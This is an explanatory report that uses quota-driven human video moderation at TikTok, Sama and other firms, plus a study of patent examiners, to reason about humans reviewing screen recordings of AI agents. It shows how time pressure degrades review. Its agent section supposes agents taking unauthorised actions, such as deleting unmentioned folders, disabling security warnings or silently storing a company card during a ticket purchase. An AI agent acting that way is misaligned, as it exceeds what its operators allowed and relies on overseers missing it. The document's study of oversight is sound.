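# Quota-driven video content moderation as a precedent for reviewing AI agent session recordings

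## Commercial video moderation and agent session recordings

Content moderation means checking posts on an online platform against the law and the platform's own rules. A moderator or software decides whether a post stays up, is removed or reaches fewer people. On the large social networks this is paid work, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimates in *What is content moderation?* that hundreds of thousands of people may do it.

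Users of the short-video platform TikTok published more than 42.2 billion videos in the second quarter of 2026, or about 460 million a day, and TikTok removed 188.3 million of them, roughly 0.4%, according to company figures reported in allAfrica's *Kenya*. No workforce could watch them all, so software screens the videos first and people review a small, selected part. These reviewers commonly have a quota of items to decide per hour or shift, often hundreds of videos a shift, and face consequences for falling short.

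Companies that run AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, can now record the screen while an agent works and have someone watch the recording. Video moderation is a precedent for this because platforms have years of experience with people judging footage quickly.

### From upload to appeal

TikTok's software scans videos before they go up. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, lists what the scan covers: keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio. According to The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026), the software can also combine signals, such as a cigarette and the position of a hand. If the scan finds nothing, the video goes up. If it finds a clear violation with high confidence (TikTok gives nudity as an example), the software removes the video without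 human review. Doubtful cases go to a person. These include a birthday party video in which a teenager holds a brown glass bottle, because the software has trouble telling kombucha from alcohol.

A video that passes the scan can still reach a moderator later. A viewer may report it, or TikTok's systems may send it for another review simply because it has become popular.

Either way, the video joins a queue, and a reviewer opens it. TikTok's software marks frames that contain suspicious objects so the reviewer can find them quickly. The Trust and Safety Professional Association, the field's professional body, describes similar aids in *Metrics for Content Moderation*, including timestamps, keyboard shortcuts and written guidance on how much of a long video to review. Under such guidance, a video can count as reviewed even if the reviewer did not watch it to the end.

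The reviewer then applies a general policy to a particular video. TikTok's Community Guidelines apply worldwide, but moderators work from regional playbooks adapted to local law, language and custom. The reviewer picks a category, such as "alcohol, tobacco and drugs" or "shocking and graphic content", and an action. TikTok can remove the video, keep it out of the recommendation feed, restrict it by age, warn the uploader, suspend some of the account's features or ban the account. If no category applies, as when the bottle in a party video holds kombucha, the reviewer approves the video. TSPA advises platforms to keep the options few and the categories clearly separate so that reviewers can decide faster.

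A colleague, a subject expert or a dedicated quality reviewer judges some of the videos again, and a decision that they find incorrect counts as an error. TSPA sorts the errors into false positives (action against a harmless video), false negatives (a violation left up), wrong selections and technical errors. If TikTok removes a video, it tells the uploader why, and the uploader can appeal to have a moderator review it again. The moderators' decisions are also used to train the software, which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism says is ultimately meant to replace them.

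### Who does the reviewing

Some moderators work directly for the platform, but many others work for contractors. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has paid firms such as Accenture for manual review (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026), and its main moderation contractor in Dublin is Covalen. Much of the outsourced work goes to countries with lower wages. *Inside content moderation*, by Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, names the Philippines and Kenya, and points out that people elsewhere, largely in the Global North, write the guidelines and build the algorithms. Moderators may therefore have to judge jokes from countries they have never visited, using rules they had no part in writing.

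Meta has cited about 15,000 moderators. The usual figure for TikTok is 40,000, but TikTok calls these people "safety professionals" in *Our approach to content moderation*, and its California filing describes safety staff who write policies, design features and maintain detection rules. The number who watch videos must be below 40,000.

The number of human moderators is probably falling. Meta said in March 2026 that it would cut back on outside vendors and rely more on AI, and Covalen announced 720 dismissals that spring, according to infoLibre's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*. Meta defends the change with its own tests, in which newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and caught 10% more violations. But in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a bdnews24 summary of reporting by The Guardian, Meta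 employees describe "skeleton teams" and tools that misread nuance, especially outside English. Meta's percentages are relative, so without the underlying error rates they don't show how often either the software or the humans make mistakes.

### What platforms measure

TSPA warns that companies use the same name for different measures, so the terms need fixing.

- **Handling time** is the measured time from opening an item to recording a decision on it. TSPA also calls it review time.
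- **Accuracy score** is the share of a reviewer's checked decisions that match the decision of a second reviewer or quality analyst.
- **Prevalence** is the share of items in a queue that contain what the reviewer is looking for.
- **Recall** is the share of real violations that the reviewer catches.
- **Precision** is the share of the reviewer's flagged items that are real violations.

A reviewer's score for the same shift can vary widely depending on the measure. Suppose a queue holds 1,000 videos and 50 of them break the rules, a prevalence of 5%. The reviewer flags 60 videos, of which 40 are real violations. Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and precision is 40 out of 60, or about 67%. The reviewer has made 30 mistakes by missing 10 violations and flagging 20 harmless videos, so a flawless checker who went over all 1,000 decisions would give an accuracy score of 97%.

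Higher recall usually means lower precision. A reviewer who flags anything faintly suspicious will miss fewer violations but wrongly flag more innocent people. TSPA accepts this tradeoff when a miss could lead to imminent physical harm, even if avoiding each false negative means several false positives.

TSPA uses "prevalence" to mean the rate of violations across the whole platform, and estimates it from a random sample of all content. A queue contains content that software and users picked because something looked wrong, so violations should be much more common there than on the platform as a whole. Estimating the platform-wide rate is expensive, and rarer violations require larger samples.

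A platform can measure reviewers' speed at almost no cost because its system already logs decision counts and handling times. To check whether the decisions were right, it has to pay someone to make them again. This difference probably explains some of the appeal of quotas, and it would apply to any employer of reviewers, whatever footage they review.

### What automation leaves for people

Much of the public data on this division of labour exists because a European law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires it. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that online services must report on their moderation at least once a year, including how many items they took down and how often their automated systems err. Very large platforms must report every six months and also describe their moderation teams, including their qualifications and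 languages. The Commission's examples include an error rate for software but none for human reviewers.

TikTok's seventh DSA report, as relayed by Hutchinson (2026) in *TikTok continues to add users in EU*, says that the company removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026. Automated systems made 94.1% of the removals, and 3,738 people worked as moderators. That was 41% fewer moderators than the 6,354 TikTok reported in October 2024 for the first half of that year, according to Kroet (2024) in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*. Over the same period, TikTok's EU audience grew from 150 million, the company's figure in *Digital Services Act* (2024), to 189 million. The number of users per moderator therefore rose from about 24,000 to about 51,000.

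Some of the fall could reflect a change in how moderators are counted, because the Commission standardised the format of the reports in July 2025. But TikTok also cut jobs, and infoLibre reports that moderation teams of 300 in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany lost theirs in 2025. The latest count predates a reorganisation in Ireland that TikTok announced in July 2026. infoLibre puts the Irish cuts at 667 jobs, while Moise (2026), in *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*, gives about 300, with hundreds of new specialist posts planned in Dublin. The cuts don't break a staffing rule, because the DSA contains none, as Virkkunen (2025) confirmed in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*.

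The 94.1% is easy to overinterpret, partly because it covers more than videos. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that the company removed 27.8 million items in the EU in the first half of 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives a total of 112 million for the second half, when TikTok began to count comments alongside videos, livestreams, ads and product listings. For videos alone, the worldwide figure is higher, at 97.4% in the second quarter of 2026. In South Korea it was about 87% in the first quarter, perhaps because more cases there depend on language and local context.

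More importantly, 94.1% is a share of removals, not of reviewing. The remaining 5.9% is about 6.1 million items in six months, or roughly 1,640 for each of the 3,738 moderators and 13 per working day. This estimate is rough because not every moderator reviews full time and some removals involve no video. Still, 13 removals is very few compared with a quota of hundreds of decisions. Most of a moderator's decisions in a shift must end in something other than a removal, such as a video left alone, a lesser restriction or an appeal.

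TikTok also reports that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU were correct in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. TikTok calls this precision, which is the right term if the decisions are removals. Even taken at face value, the figure would mean about 2.5 million mistaken removals in six months. It also doesn't measure recall, the share of violations that the software catches. Former moderators who spoke about the Irish cuts gave examples of both kinds of failure. One said that the software mistakes a hand held in the shape of a gun for a firearm and stains on a wall for blood, and that it misses coded messages written in emoji. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits TikTok's own description of what it sends to human moderators, which includes misinformation, bullying and other content that depends on context.

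### Recordings of AI agents

An AI agent receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out step by step. An agent that operates a computer views the screen, clicks or types something, and repeats this until it judges the task complete. A session recording is a screen video or a sequence of screenshots showing what the agent did. It may show web pages opening, forms being filled in, files moving between folders or text commands scrolling past in a window. A recording of an agent looking up a train time may last under a minute, while a recording of a programming job can run for hours, with long stretches in which little happens.

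A reviewer of an agent session recording looks for unauthorised actions, meaning steps that the task or the operator's rules did not permit. Some are obvious, such as deleting a folder that nobody mentioned, emailing a stranger or switching off a security warning that stood in the agent's way. Others are easy to miss because the screen looks ordinary when they happen. Suppose an office asks an agent to buy the cheapest refundable train ticket. The agent compares fares, enters the passenger's name and pays, but in the ninth minute of the 14-minute recording it also ticks a box that stores the company's card with the seller. The reviewer has to be paying attention during the second or two in which the box changes, and needs the office's instructions to judge whether ticking it was a violation.

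A moderation-style quota could change how many recordings like this one reviewers get through, what share of the unauthorised actions they catch, how many harmless sessions they flag by mistake, and what the work does to them. Video moderation can help predict these effects only so far as the two jobs are alike, and the length of the recordings is an immediate difficulty. At normal speed and without a break, a reviewer can watch 34 recordings of 14 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Under a quota of several hundred, they would have to skip most of the footage.

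## Quotas and the seconds they leave for each video

Accounts of how fast moderators work usually give a number of seconds per video, but that number can mean four different things. A cap of 50 seconds means that no video may take longer. A target average of 50 seconds lets a moderator spend longer on some videos by being quicker with others. For example, nine decisions of 30 seconds and one of 230 average 50 seconds. A time budget is working time divided by the number of items in the quota, so a quota of 576 items in eight hours leaves an average of 50 seconds for each. Handling time is the time moderators actually spend, which may be shorter or longer than the target.

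The best-documented target comes from Nairobi, where the contractor Sama moderated Facebook posts from 2019 to 2023. In *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, a TIME investigation, Perrigo (2022) reports that each week Sama compared every moderator's average handling time with a target of 50 seconds. Employees said the target could rise to 70 seconds or fall to 36, depending on workload and staffing. In eight hours logged in to Facebook's review software, a moderator would handle 411 items at an average of 70 seconds, 576 at 50 or 800 at 36. The items included pictures as well as videos.

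Other Sama moderators describe the 50 seconds as if it were a cap. In *Content moderation*, Gebrekidan (2024), a former Sama moderator, quotes a colleague who had to deal with every item "within 50 seconds". But the colleague adds that delays would hurt her average handling time, so she was probably working to an average too. In a 2023 Financial Times article carried by the NZ Herald, moderators put the requirement at 50 or 55 seconds.

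### Reported targets at TikTok

TikTok moderators describe tighter targets. *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022), from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, draws on interviews with nine moderators in Bogotá who reviewed TikTok videos for the outsourcing company Teleperformance. One, whom the Bureau calls Álvaro, had a target of 900 videos a day, with about 15 seconds to view each. He worked from 6am to 3pm with two hours of breaks. Those seven working hours allow 28 seconds per video, nearly twice his figure of 15 seconds.

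The two numbers are compatible if the 15 seconds cover only viewing. Watching 900 videos for 15 seconds each takes three hours and 45 minutes, which leaves more than three hours for tasks such as choosing policy categories and waiting for videos to load. Álvaro may also have been estimating loosely. The 28-second figure is better for comparisons with other workplaces because it includes the time spent on the decision.

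Reece Young and Ashley Velez, who moderated TikTok videos from home in the United States for two contractors, sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, in March 2022. According to Michigan Public's *Former TikTok moderators sue over emotional toll of 'extremely disturbing' videos*, they alleged that moderators had to review each video for "no longer than 25 seconds" and often watched several at once to meet their quotas. The 25 seconds is a maximum, and a moderator who watches two videos side by side for that long can give each an average of only 12.5 seconds of undivided attention.

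The plaintiffs described a 12-hour day with 90 minutes of breaks. In the remaining 10.5 hours, a moderator watching videos back to back for 25 seconds each would get through 1,512, about the same as an Indian target of 1,500 items per shift. A later version of the complaint, Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Second Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2022), mentions up to 1,000 videos a day with 15 seconds for each. The lawyers cite the Bureau's article for these figures, so the complaint doesn't independently confirm the Bogotá figures.

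The most recent numbers come from *Unveiling* (Gebrekidan, 2026). Gebrekidan interviewed 11 TikTok workers in London for a report she completed in August 2025. They said TikTok first set a target of 1,000 videos a day and later changed it to 172 an hour, which leaves 20.9 seconds per video. If moderators reviewed videos for eight hours a day, the first target left 28.8 seconds, so the change cut their time per video by about a quarter.

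| Workplace and date | Source | Reported figure | Type of figure | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, through Sama, Nairobi, 2022 | Perrigo: interviews and internal documents | 50 seconds, ranging from 36 to 70 | Target average | 28,800 s ÷ 50 s = 576 items in eight hours |
| Facebook, through Sama, Nairobi, 2023 | NZ Herald: interviews, including with people suing Meta | 50 or 55 seconds per item | Cap or target average (unclear) | 28,800 s ÷ 55 s = 524 items in eight hours |
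| TikTok, through Teleperformance, Bogotá, 2022 | Bureau of Investigative Journalism: anonymous testimony | 900 videos a day, about 15 seconds to view each | Quota | 25,200 s ÷ 900 = 28 s |
| The same, for videos of up to a minute | Bureau of Investigative Journalism: anonymous testimony | 200 to 250 videos a shift | Quota | 25,200 s ÷ 250 = 101 s; ÷ 200 = 126 s, if the shift has seven working hours |
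| TikTok, through contractors, US, 2021 | Michigan Public: allegations in a lawsuit | No more than 25 seconds, several videos at once | Cap | 37,800 s ÷ 25 s = 1,512 videos, if watched one at a time |
| TikTok, London, about 2020 | Gebrekidan: anonymous testimony | 1,000 videos a day | Quota | 28,800 s ÷ 1,000 = 28.8 s, if the day has eight working hours |
| TikTok, London, by August 2025 | Gebrekidan: anonymous testimony | 172 videos an hour | Quota | 3,600 s ÷ 172 = 20.9 s |

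The time budgets in the table are upper limits because they assume that moderators spend all their working hours reviewing. Meetings and slow-loading videos reduce the time available for each video. None of the accounts includes logged handling times, so the time moderators actually spent is largely unknown. The closest thing to a measurement is Álvaro's recollection of a shift in which he reviewed only 700 videos, an average of 36 seconds each.

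### Double speed and unwatched footage

The London moderators said that they had to watch every video in full and mostly did so at double speed. Even at that speed, a 60-second video takes 30 seconds, about nine more than the average of 20.9 seconds allowed, and the moderator still has to make a decision. To get back to the average, they would have to finish the next video in under 12 seconds, including the decision.

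Whether moderators can meet the target therefore depends on how long the videos are. If a decision takes five seconds after the video ends, about 16 seconds remain for viewing, enough for 32 seconds of footage at double speed. Moderators can then watch everything only if the videos average 32 seconds or less. In a queue of only 60-second and 15-second videos, at most 37% could be 60 seconds long. If more were, moderators would have to miss the target, skip footage or play several videos at once, as Young and Velez alleged.

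Looking up a rule also takes time. The London moderators had one minute to check the policy guidelines when deciding which to apply. A moderator who took the full minute would use almost all the time allotted for three videos.

A platform can avoid some of this by setting different quotas for different video lengths. The Bogotá moderator who worked on videos of up to a minute had to review only 200 to 250 per shift. Over seven hours, that leaves about 101 seconds each, even at 250 videos, which is enough to watch a one-minute video at normal speed and spend 41 seconds deciding. The contrast with London suggests that it is hard to judge pressure from the number of videos per shift without knowing their length.

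Sama's moderators had the same target average whether a video lasted a few minutes or several hours. They could meet it because Facebook's guidelines, which Perrigo saw, let them approve a video after watching 15 seconds if the title, transcript, top comments and thumbnail looked innocent and neither users nor software had flagged a particular moment. Fifteen seconds is 0.2% of a two-hour video. A Meta spokesperson said the rule let moderators use their judgement and avoid wasting time on long videos that did not appear to break the rules.

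Perrigo suggests that this practice might explain why hate speech stayed up in Ethiopia. One example is a two-hour Facebook Live video in which the speaker said that people married to members of two major ethnic groups were traitors. An Ethiopian digital rights group told TIME in March 2021 that it had reported the video, but it stayed online for at least three more months. The explanation is plausible, but only the video's review history could show that a moderator had opened it and stopped after 15 seconds.

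TikTok's live moderators in London described the opposite rule. One of them, whom Gebrekidan calls Sofia, had to watch each live stream in full, even if it took several hours. Moderators can't speed up a stream that is still running. A three-hour stream takes as long as 516 videos at the London pace, so a quota that counted a stream and a video as one item each would make little sense. The workers gave Gebrekidan no numerical target for live streams.

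### How employers enforce the pace

Employers also track how much of the shift moderators spend reviewing, because moderators could otherwise meet a target average easily by working quickly for an hour and then resting. In London, this measure was called the utilisation rate. Bathroom trips lowered it, and meetings and wellness sessions didn't count towards it. At Sama, moderators on the early shift had to be logged in at 7am and complete eight hours of production time. Anyone who logged in late had to make up the minutes after work, at the weekend or during a break.

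In the US lawsuit, Young and Velez alleged that TikTok's review software flagged breaks as short as a couple of minutes. They also alleged that TikTok withheld pay for time spent away from the software outside scheduled breaks and threatened to demote moderators who did not meet the time requirements.

Suppose a London moderator takes a ten-minute break and the 172-video target covers the full clock hour. The moderator falls about 29 videos behind. To catch up over the following hour, they would have to review about 201 videos, at just under 18 seconds each.

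Employers then compare moderators' results with their targets and tie part of their pay to them. In Bogotá, Álvaro earned a base salary of 1.2 million pesos a month and could earn a bonus of 300,000, a quarter of his salary, if he met his targets for productivity, timekeeping and accuracy. He said he usually earned close to the base salary. Other moderators usually received their bonus, but one called it impossible to attain.

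In London, bonuses depended partly on how colleagues performed. One moderator told Gebrekidan that someone who did 0.2% better might get a bonus that he would miss. This makes the effective target higher than the official one, since meeting the quota does little to earn a bonus if everyone else exceeds it. Another worker said TikTok had also cut bonuses from two a year to one. At Sama, moderators could earn an extra $100 every three months, but they lost it if their accuracy fell below 90%.

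Moderators who fall too far behind can face formal discipline. Álvaro received an "action form" for "work avoidance" after the shift in which he reviewed 700 videos, 78% of his target. One action form ruled out the whole month's bonus, so a single slow shift could cost him a fifth of his maximum pay. He received another form for returning a few minutes late from a break.

Sama's process was more gradual. A moderator who took too long might first get a reprimand from a team leader. If the problem continued, Sama would take the moderator off Facebook work and send them to an internal training programme. The moderator whom Perrigo calls Idris believed dismissal could follow, but he did not describe a case of it.

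TikTok's London office used performance improvement plans, which set out what an employee must improve to keep the job. One moderator described the plans as a way to get rid of people whose accuracy was below 90% at least three times in a row. A moderator could therefore meet the hourly target and still be put on a plan for making mistakes. Casey Newton, a journalist who investigated Facebook's contractor Cognizant in Phoenix, Arizona, also found that moderators could lose their jobs over a handful of errors a week.

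### Company replies and the end of the lawsuit

Meta denies that it imposes quotas. In 2018 Ellen Silver, then Facebook's vice president of operations, wrote that reviewers didn't have to evaluate any set number of posts. A spokesperson later told TIME that Meta asks contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they need. The company added in its reply to the Financial Times that "efficiency and effectiveness" were important.

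These statements could be literally true. Idris said the pressure came from Sama's managers, who worried about what Facebook would think of slow handling times, and a target average isn't a set number of posts. But a moderator who must spend eight hours logged in and average 50 seconds per item in practice has a quota of 576 items. Sama didn't answer TIME's questions about its targets. Perrigo (2022) reported in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise* that Sama announced pay rises of 30% to 50% two weeks after the article. Moderators who spoke to the Financial Times the following year still described a requirement of 50 or 55 seconds.

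TikTok and Teleperformance didn't respond to the Bureau's detailed allegations but issued general statements about employee wellbeing. TikTok also declined to comment on the US lawsuit. It has therefore neither confirmed nor disputed the figures from Bogotá and the lawsuit.

The lawsuit ended before a trial could settle whether the US targets existed as described. In May 2023, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the plaintiffs' negligence claim to continue but rejected their claim under California's unfair competition law, in its *Order re Motion to Dismiss*. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance had argued that the plaintiffs couldn't claim it had stopped their employers from introducing safety measures.

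The judge, Vince Chhabria, found the claim about the quotas harder to decide than the one about the software's design. An independent contractor normally has to judge whether its workers can do a job safely, so the moderation firms arguably should have objected to unreasonable quotas. But the plaintiffs alleged that TikTok imposed the quotas through its own software and that the quotas kept moderators from using the little therapy their employers offered. Chhabria found this enough for the claim to proceed. At that stage a judge has to accept the factual allegations as true, so the ruling isn't evidence for them.

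According to Shaak's *Class Action*, Chhabria sent Velez's claims to arbitration, a private process outside the courts, in October 2023 because Velez had signed an agreement with her employer. Young wanted to represent other moderators too. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Deny Class Certification* put the proposed class at roughly 12,600 people, or about 4,100 to 4,300 without those who had signed arbitration agreements. But in February 2025 the court refused to let the case proceed as a class action, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Content Moderator Denied Class Status in Mental Harm Case* (2025). Young settled with TikTok on 8 August 2025, and Chhabria dismissed the case the following week. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025) describes the settlement as unspecified.

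### How far the figures can be trusted

The evidence is strongest for Sama. Perrigo interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees and saw several performance reviews that compared moderators with targets for handling time and quality, so there is little doubt that Sama measured people against such targets. The 50-second figure depends more on what employees said, but many of them gave that number or one close to it. Their accounts aren't entirely independent. Gebrekidan, who wrote the 2024 report, also appears in the Financial Times article, and one of the moderators quoted there was suing Meta and Sama.

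The evidence about TikTok is mostly testimony. Moderators who agree to speak to journalists or unions may be unhappier than their colleagues, and those suing an employer have a reason to describe the work at its worst. A union branch also supported Gebrekidan's London report while TikTok workers were seeking union recognition. The reported daily quotas are still fairly credible. A daily target is a simple number that moderators see all the time, so they are less likely to misremember it than how long they spent on each video. Workers in Bogotá and London, with different employers, gave nearly the same range of 900 to 1,000 videos a day.

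The figure of 172 an hour is less certain because it comes from a single report, although such a specific number seems unlikely to have been invented. The 25-second cap is the least reliable of the TikTok figures because it comes from a lawsuit that ended without a finding on the facts, and it is given without the number of videos playing at once.

Newer figures are scarce. In April, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) still described moderators as facing "gruelling targets" but gave no numbers. A 2026 article by the news outlet Zeale repeats the 50-second requirement from Nairobi, where Sama had stopped moderating for Facebook three years earlier. The London target may no longer apply to many people there either. By November 2025, TikTok had cut more than 400 jobs in the city, and Gebrekidan reports that it planned to replace UK staff with contractors in Portugal.

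## How reviewers decide when time is short

A moderator with 20 seconds for a video can do the same work faster, for example by playing the video at double speed, and reach the same decision as before. Or they can do less work, by ignoring the context, leaving hard cases to colleagues or choosing whichever action takes the fewest clicks. The quota then affects what stays online as well as how quickly moderators work.

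People who have less time to decide tend to make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Reviewers may leave some violations up and take some harmless videos down, or they may mostly make one of these mistakes. A platform that knew which mistake was more common could partly correct for it. For example, if reviewers mostly left violations up, the platform could recheck approvals more often than removals.

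### Shortcuts among moderators in India

For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India about how they reach decisions, and watched some of the work by screen-share. In the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), Chatterjee says the moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds each. Not all the items were videos, since one interviewee moderated audio and another text and images. Moderators also had to be at least 95% accurate.

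The researchers describe four things that shape a moderator's decision: learned patterns, personal perceptions, knowledge shared among colleagues, and "process optimization", or finding quicker ways to work. They conclude that moderators aim for plausible decisions more than consistent ones. Two moderators could therefore treat the same post differently and each have a reasonable explanation.

One time-saving habit was to take easy items first. If an easy item takes 15 seconds and a hard one takes 60, a moderator who skips one hard item has time for four easy ones. The resulting error is a delay in deciding hard cases. An undecided case doesn't count as a wrong decision, but if it breaks the rules, it stays online in the meantime.

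Moderators also avoided actions that took many steps. An audio moderator said she would never recommend down-ranking, which makes a post less visible, because it took too long. Down-ranking required four steps in her software, while removing a post or ending a live stream required two.

The researchers give two accounts of what happened to posts that should have been down-ranked. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) write in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet* that the audio moderator skipped them, so that impersonations, for example, often stayed up until a colleague intervened. But Chatterjee says in the university's article that moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove such posts altogether. The two accounts could describe different platforms. Skipping a post leaves a violation fully visible, while removing it is a harsher penalty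 than the rules call for. Which error occurs may depend on whether the software lets moderators skip items.

Moderators also followed the software's cues without checking them. A supervisor told one moderator to make sure no words highlighted in yellow remained on a profile, and the researchers watched her delete them without considering the context. This produces false positives, because a highlighted word may be part of a joke. It probably also misses insults made up of ordinary words, which wouldn't be highlighted. Even a careful moderator might have struggled, because the software that sorts items into queues often separates them from the surrounding conversation.

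Over time, moderators also reduced the long guidelines to a short list of clear violations that they could remember. The list saves them from looking up the rules, which could take a London TikTok moderator as long as reviewing three videos. But the list is unlikely to include new or ambiguous violations, so a moderator who relies on it will probably leave that content up.

These interviews make it hard to tell how much of this the quotas caused. The moderators also had vague training and insecure jobs. The one who deleted the yellow words was following an instruction, and might have done the same even with an extra minute for each profile. People also tend to avoid extra clicks even when nobody is timing them. The researchers had no comparison group with a lighter quota, and they don't report how often the moderators' decisions were wrong. Still, the researchers saw the audio moderator skip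 the posts, and she gave lack of time as her reason. This is good evidence that the shortcuts exist, but we can learn little from it about how common they are.

A platform could test the effect of time directly by randomly giving moderators 20 or 60 seconds for the same videos and comparing their decisions with those of a careful expert panel. A search found no such experiment in content moderation. In *Delete or not to Delete*, Sekwenz and Wagner (2022) ask a related question about how measuring time affects moderators' work. They describe a simulated moderation exercise with 1,600 items coded under national and international law and Meta's rules, but they don't describe a comparison of different time limits.

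### Patent examiners with half the time

Better evidence about cause and effect comes from the United States Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention meets the legal requirements for a patent. They read the application, search for earlier patents and publications (the "prior art") and compare them with the claimed invention, which takes an average of 19 hours per application. Examiners have a quota too. According to Frakes and Wasserman, they earn up to two credits per application, and the office strongly encourages them to reach their credit target every two weeks.

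In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used the fact that examiners get less time per application each time they are promoted. At GS-7, the lowest federal pay grade in the study, an examiner had 19.7 hours for an application concerning compound tools. At GS-14, the highest, the same examiner would have 10.2 hours. For applications concerning artificial intelligence, the time fell from 45.1 hours to 23.4.

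The study covers about 9,000 examiners and more than 1.1 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so the results don't simply reflect some examiners being more lenient than others. Supervisors generally assigned applications at random within a technical field, which makes it unlikely that promoted examiners received better inventions. Frakes and Wasserman also checked two things an examiner can't influence, the applicant's size and whether the applicant had already filed in Europe or Japan, and found that neither changed much with promotion.

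| Measure | Sample average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 | Change after controlling for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.8% | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Share of rejections based on obviousness | 45.4% | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Share of prior art citations that came from the examiner | 54.6% | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| US patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan, among those sought in all three | 44.2% | Not given | −7.0 points |

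Patent examiners with less time granted more patents, and the extra patents seem to have been weaker. This is partly because examiners rejected fewer inventions as obvious after promotion, when they had less time. These rejections take especially long because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents and argue that a skilled person would have combined them.

The errors also leaned toward granting patents. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't give a reason for rejecting it has to grant the patent. A grant needs almost no justification, while even a weak rejection takes time to write and may lead to more correspondence. Frakes and Wasserman therefore expected time pressure to produce extra grants. They estimate that if every examiner had as much time as a GS-7 examiner, the grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage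 points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. They later estimated that doubling examination time would lower the rate by 19 points, as reported in IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019).

The study's main weakness is that promotion changes more than the time allowed. The last two promotions also let examiners sign off on more decisions without a superior, so lighter supervision could explain some of the extra grants. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that brought no formal change in supervision, and then tended to fall the longer an examiner stayed at the same grade. Examiners who had spent nine years or more at GS-14 granted patents over five percentage points less often than when they first reached that grade. Examiners learning to work within the shorter time seems a likelier explanation for this fall than supervisors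 relaxing at each promotion and then slowly becoming stricter again. If so, experience can make up for some of the loss.

There is also no direct measure of which patents were invalid. The European and Japanese offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application, but they can be wrong too. Because most examiners leave the lowest grades within a year, the estimates for those grades depend on people who were promoted unusually slowly.

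The percentages can't be applied to moderation, because halving 20 hours of legal research is very different from halving 40 seconds of viewing, and moderators usually choose from a menu instead of writing out their reasons. But moderators probably share patent examiners' tendency to settle on the decision that takes the least work to justify. That decision is always a grant for an examiner and often approval for a moderator, since approval doesn't require finding the right policy category. Removal may be easier, though, if the software has already highlighted a word and removal takes two steps.

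If this is right, the design of a platform's review software can influence which mistakes hurried moderators make. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend making different actions take the same number of steps, giving moderators rulebooks they can open quickly, and using separate queues for different violations. Equal steps would remove one reason to choose the wrong penalty, but moderators would still have only 19 seconds to find the right one.

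### When faster review catches more

A quota can lower the quality of each decision and still increase the number of violations a platform catches. Suppose 180 videos are waiting, nine of them break the rules, and the platform can pay for one hour of review. At 40 seconds per video, a moderator gets through 90 videos, which contain 4.5 violations on average. If recall is 80% at this pace, the moderator catches 3.6 of them. At 20 seconds per video, the moderator gets through all 180 and, if recall drops to 60%, catches 5.4 of the nine violations.

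In this example, doubling the pace increases the number of violations caught as long as recall stays above 40%, but it may also increase the number of harmless videos removed. If the moderator wrongly removes 1% of harmless videos at the slow pace and 3% at the fast pace, wrongful removals rise from 0.9 to 5.1, while the platform catches 1.8 more violations. These error rates are invented, because the interviews and quota figures don't provide real ones. Without real rates, neither a platform nor its critics can show that a particular quota is too high.

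The faster pace also looks good partly because a single moderator working at the slower pace would leave half the videos unreviewed. With a second moderator, the platform could review all 180 at the slower pace and catch 7.2 violations. The choice between speed and accuracy therefore depends largely on how many moderators the platform is willing to pay.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses this limit as a formula for human review of AI output, citing the patent study as evidence:

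V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items to review, L is the time a proper review of one item takes, and C is the available reviewing time. If a proper review took 40 seconds, the Indian moderators' 1,500 items would need 16.7 hours, about twice the length of their shift. They would have to leave about half the items unreviewed or review less thoroughly. Naito describes the formula as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the hard part in practice is deciding what L should be.

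Naito also points out that an institution sees only the errors its reviewers detect. Hurried reviewers who miss more violations report fewer, so the queue may seem cleaner than it is. A manager who looked only at the number of violations found could take the drop as a reason to raise the quota.

### What extra time can't supply

More time helps only if the moderator can use it to reach a better decision. Someone who doesn't understand a dialect can replay a speech for an hour without noticing that a phrase is a slur. Perhaps moderators mainly lack knowledge, in which case looser quotas would change little.

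A study presented at CHI 2025, a conference on how people use computers, supports part of this argument. Researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute and several universities examined posts about the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) explains that seven participants, including journalists, activists and a former moderator, spent four months labelling posts from the social network X under rules based on X's own policies. Each week they reviewed 55 posts, a task designed to take no more than an hour.

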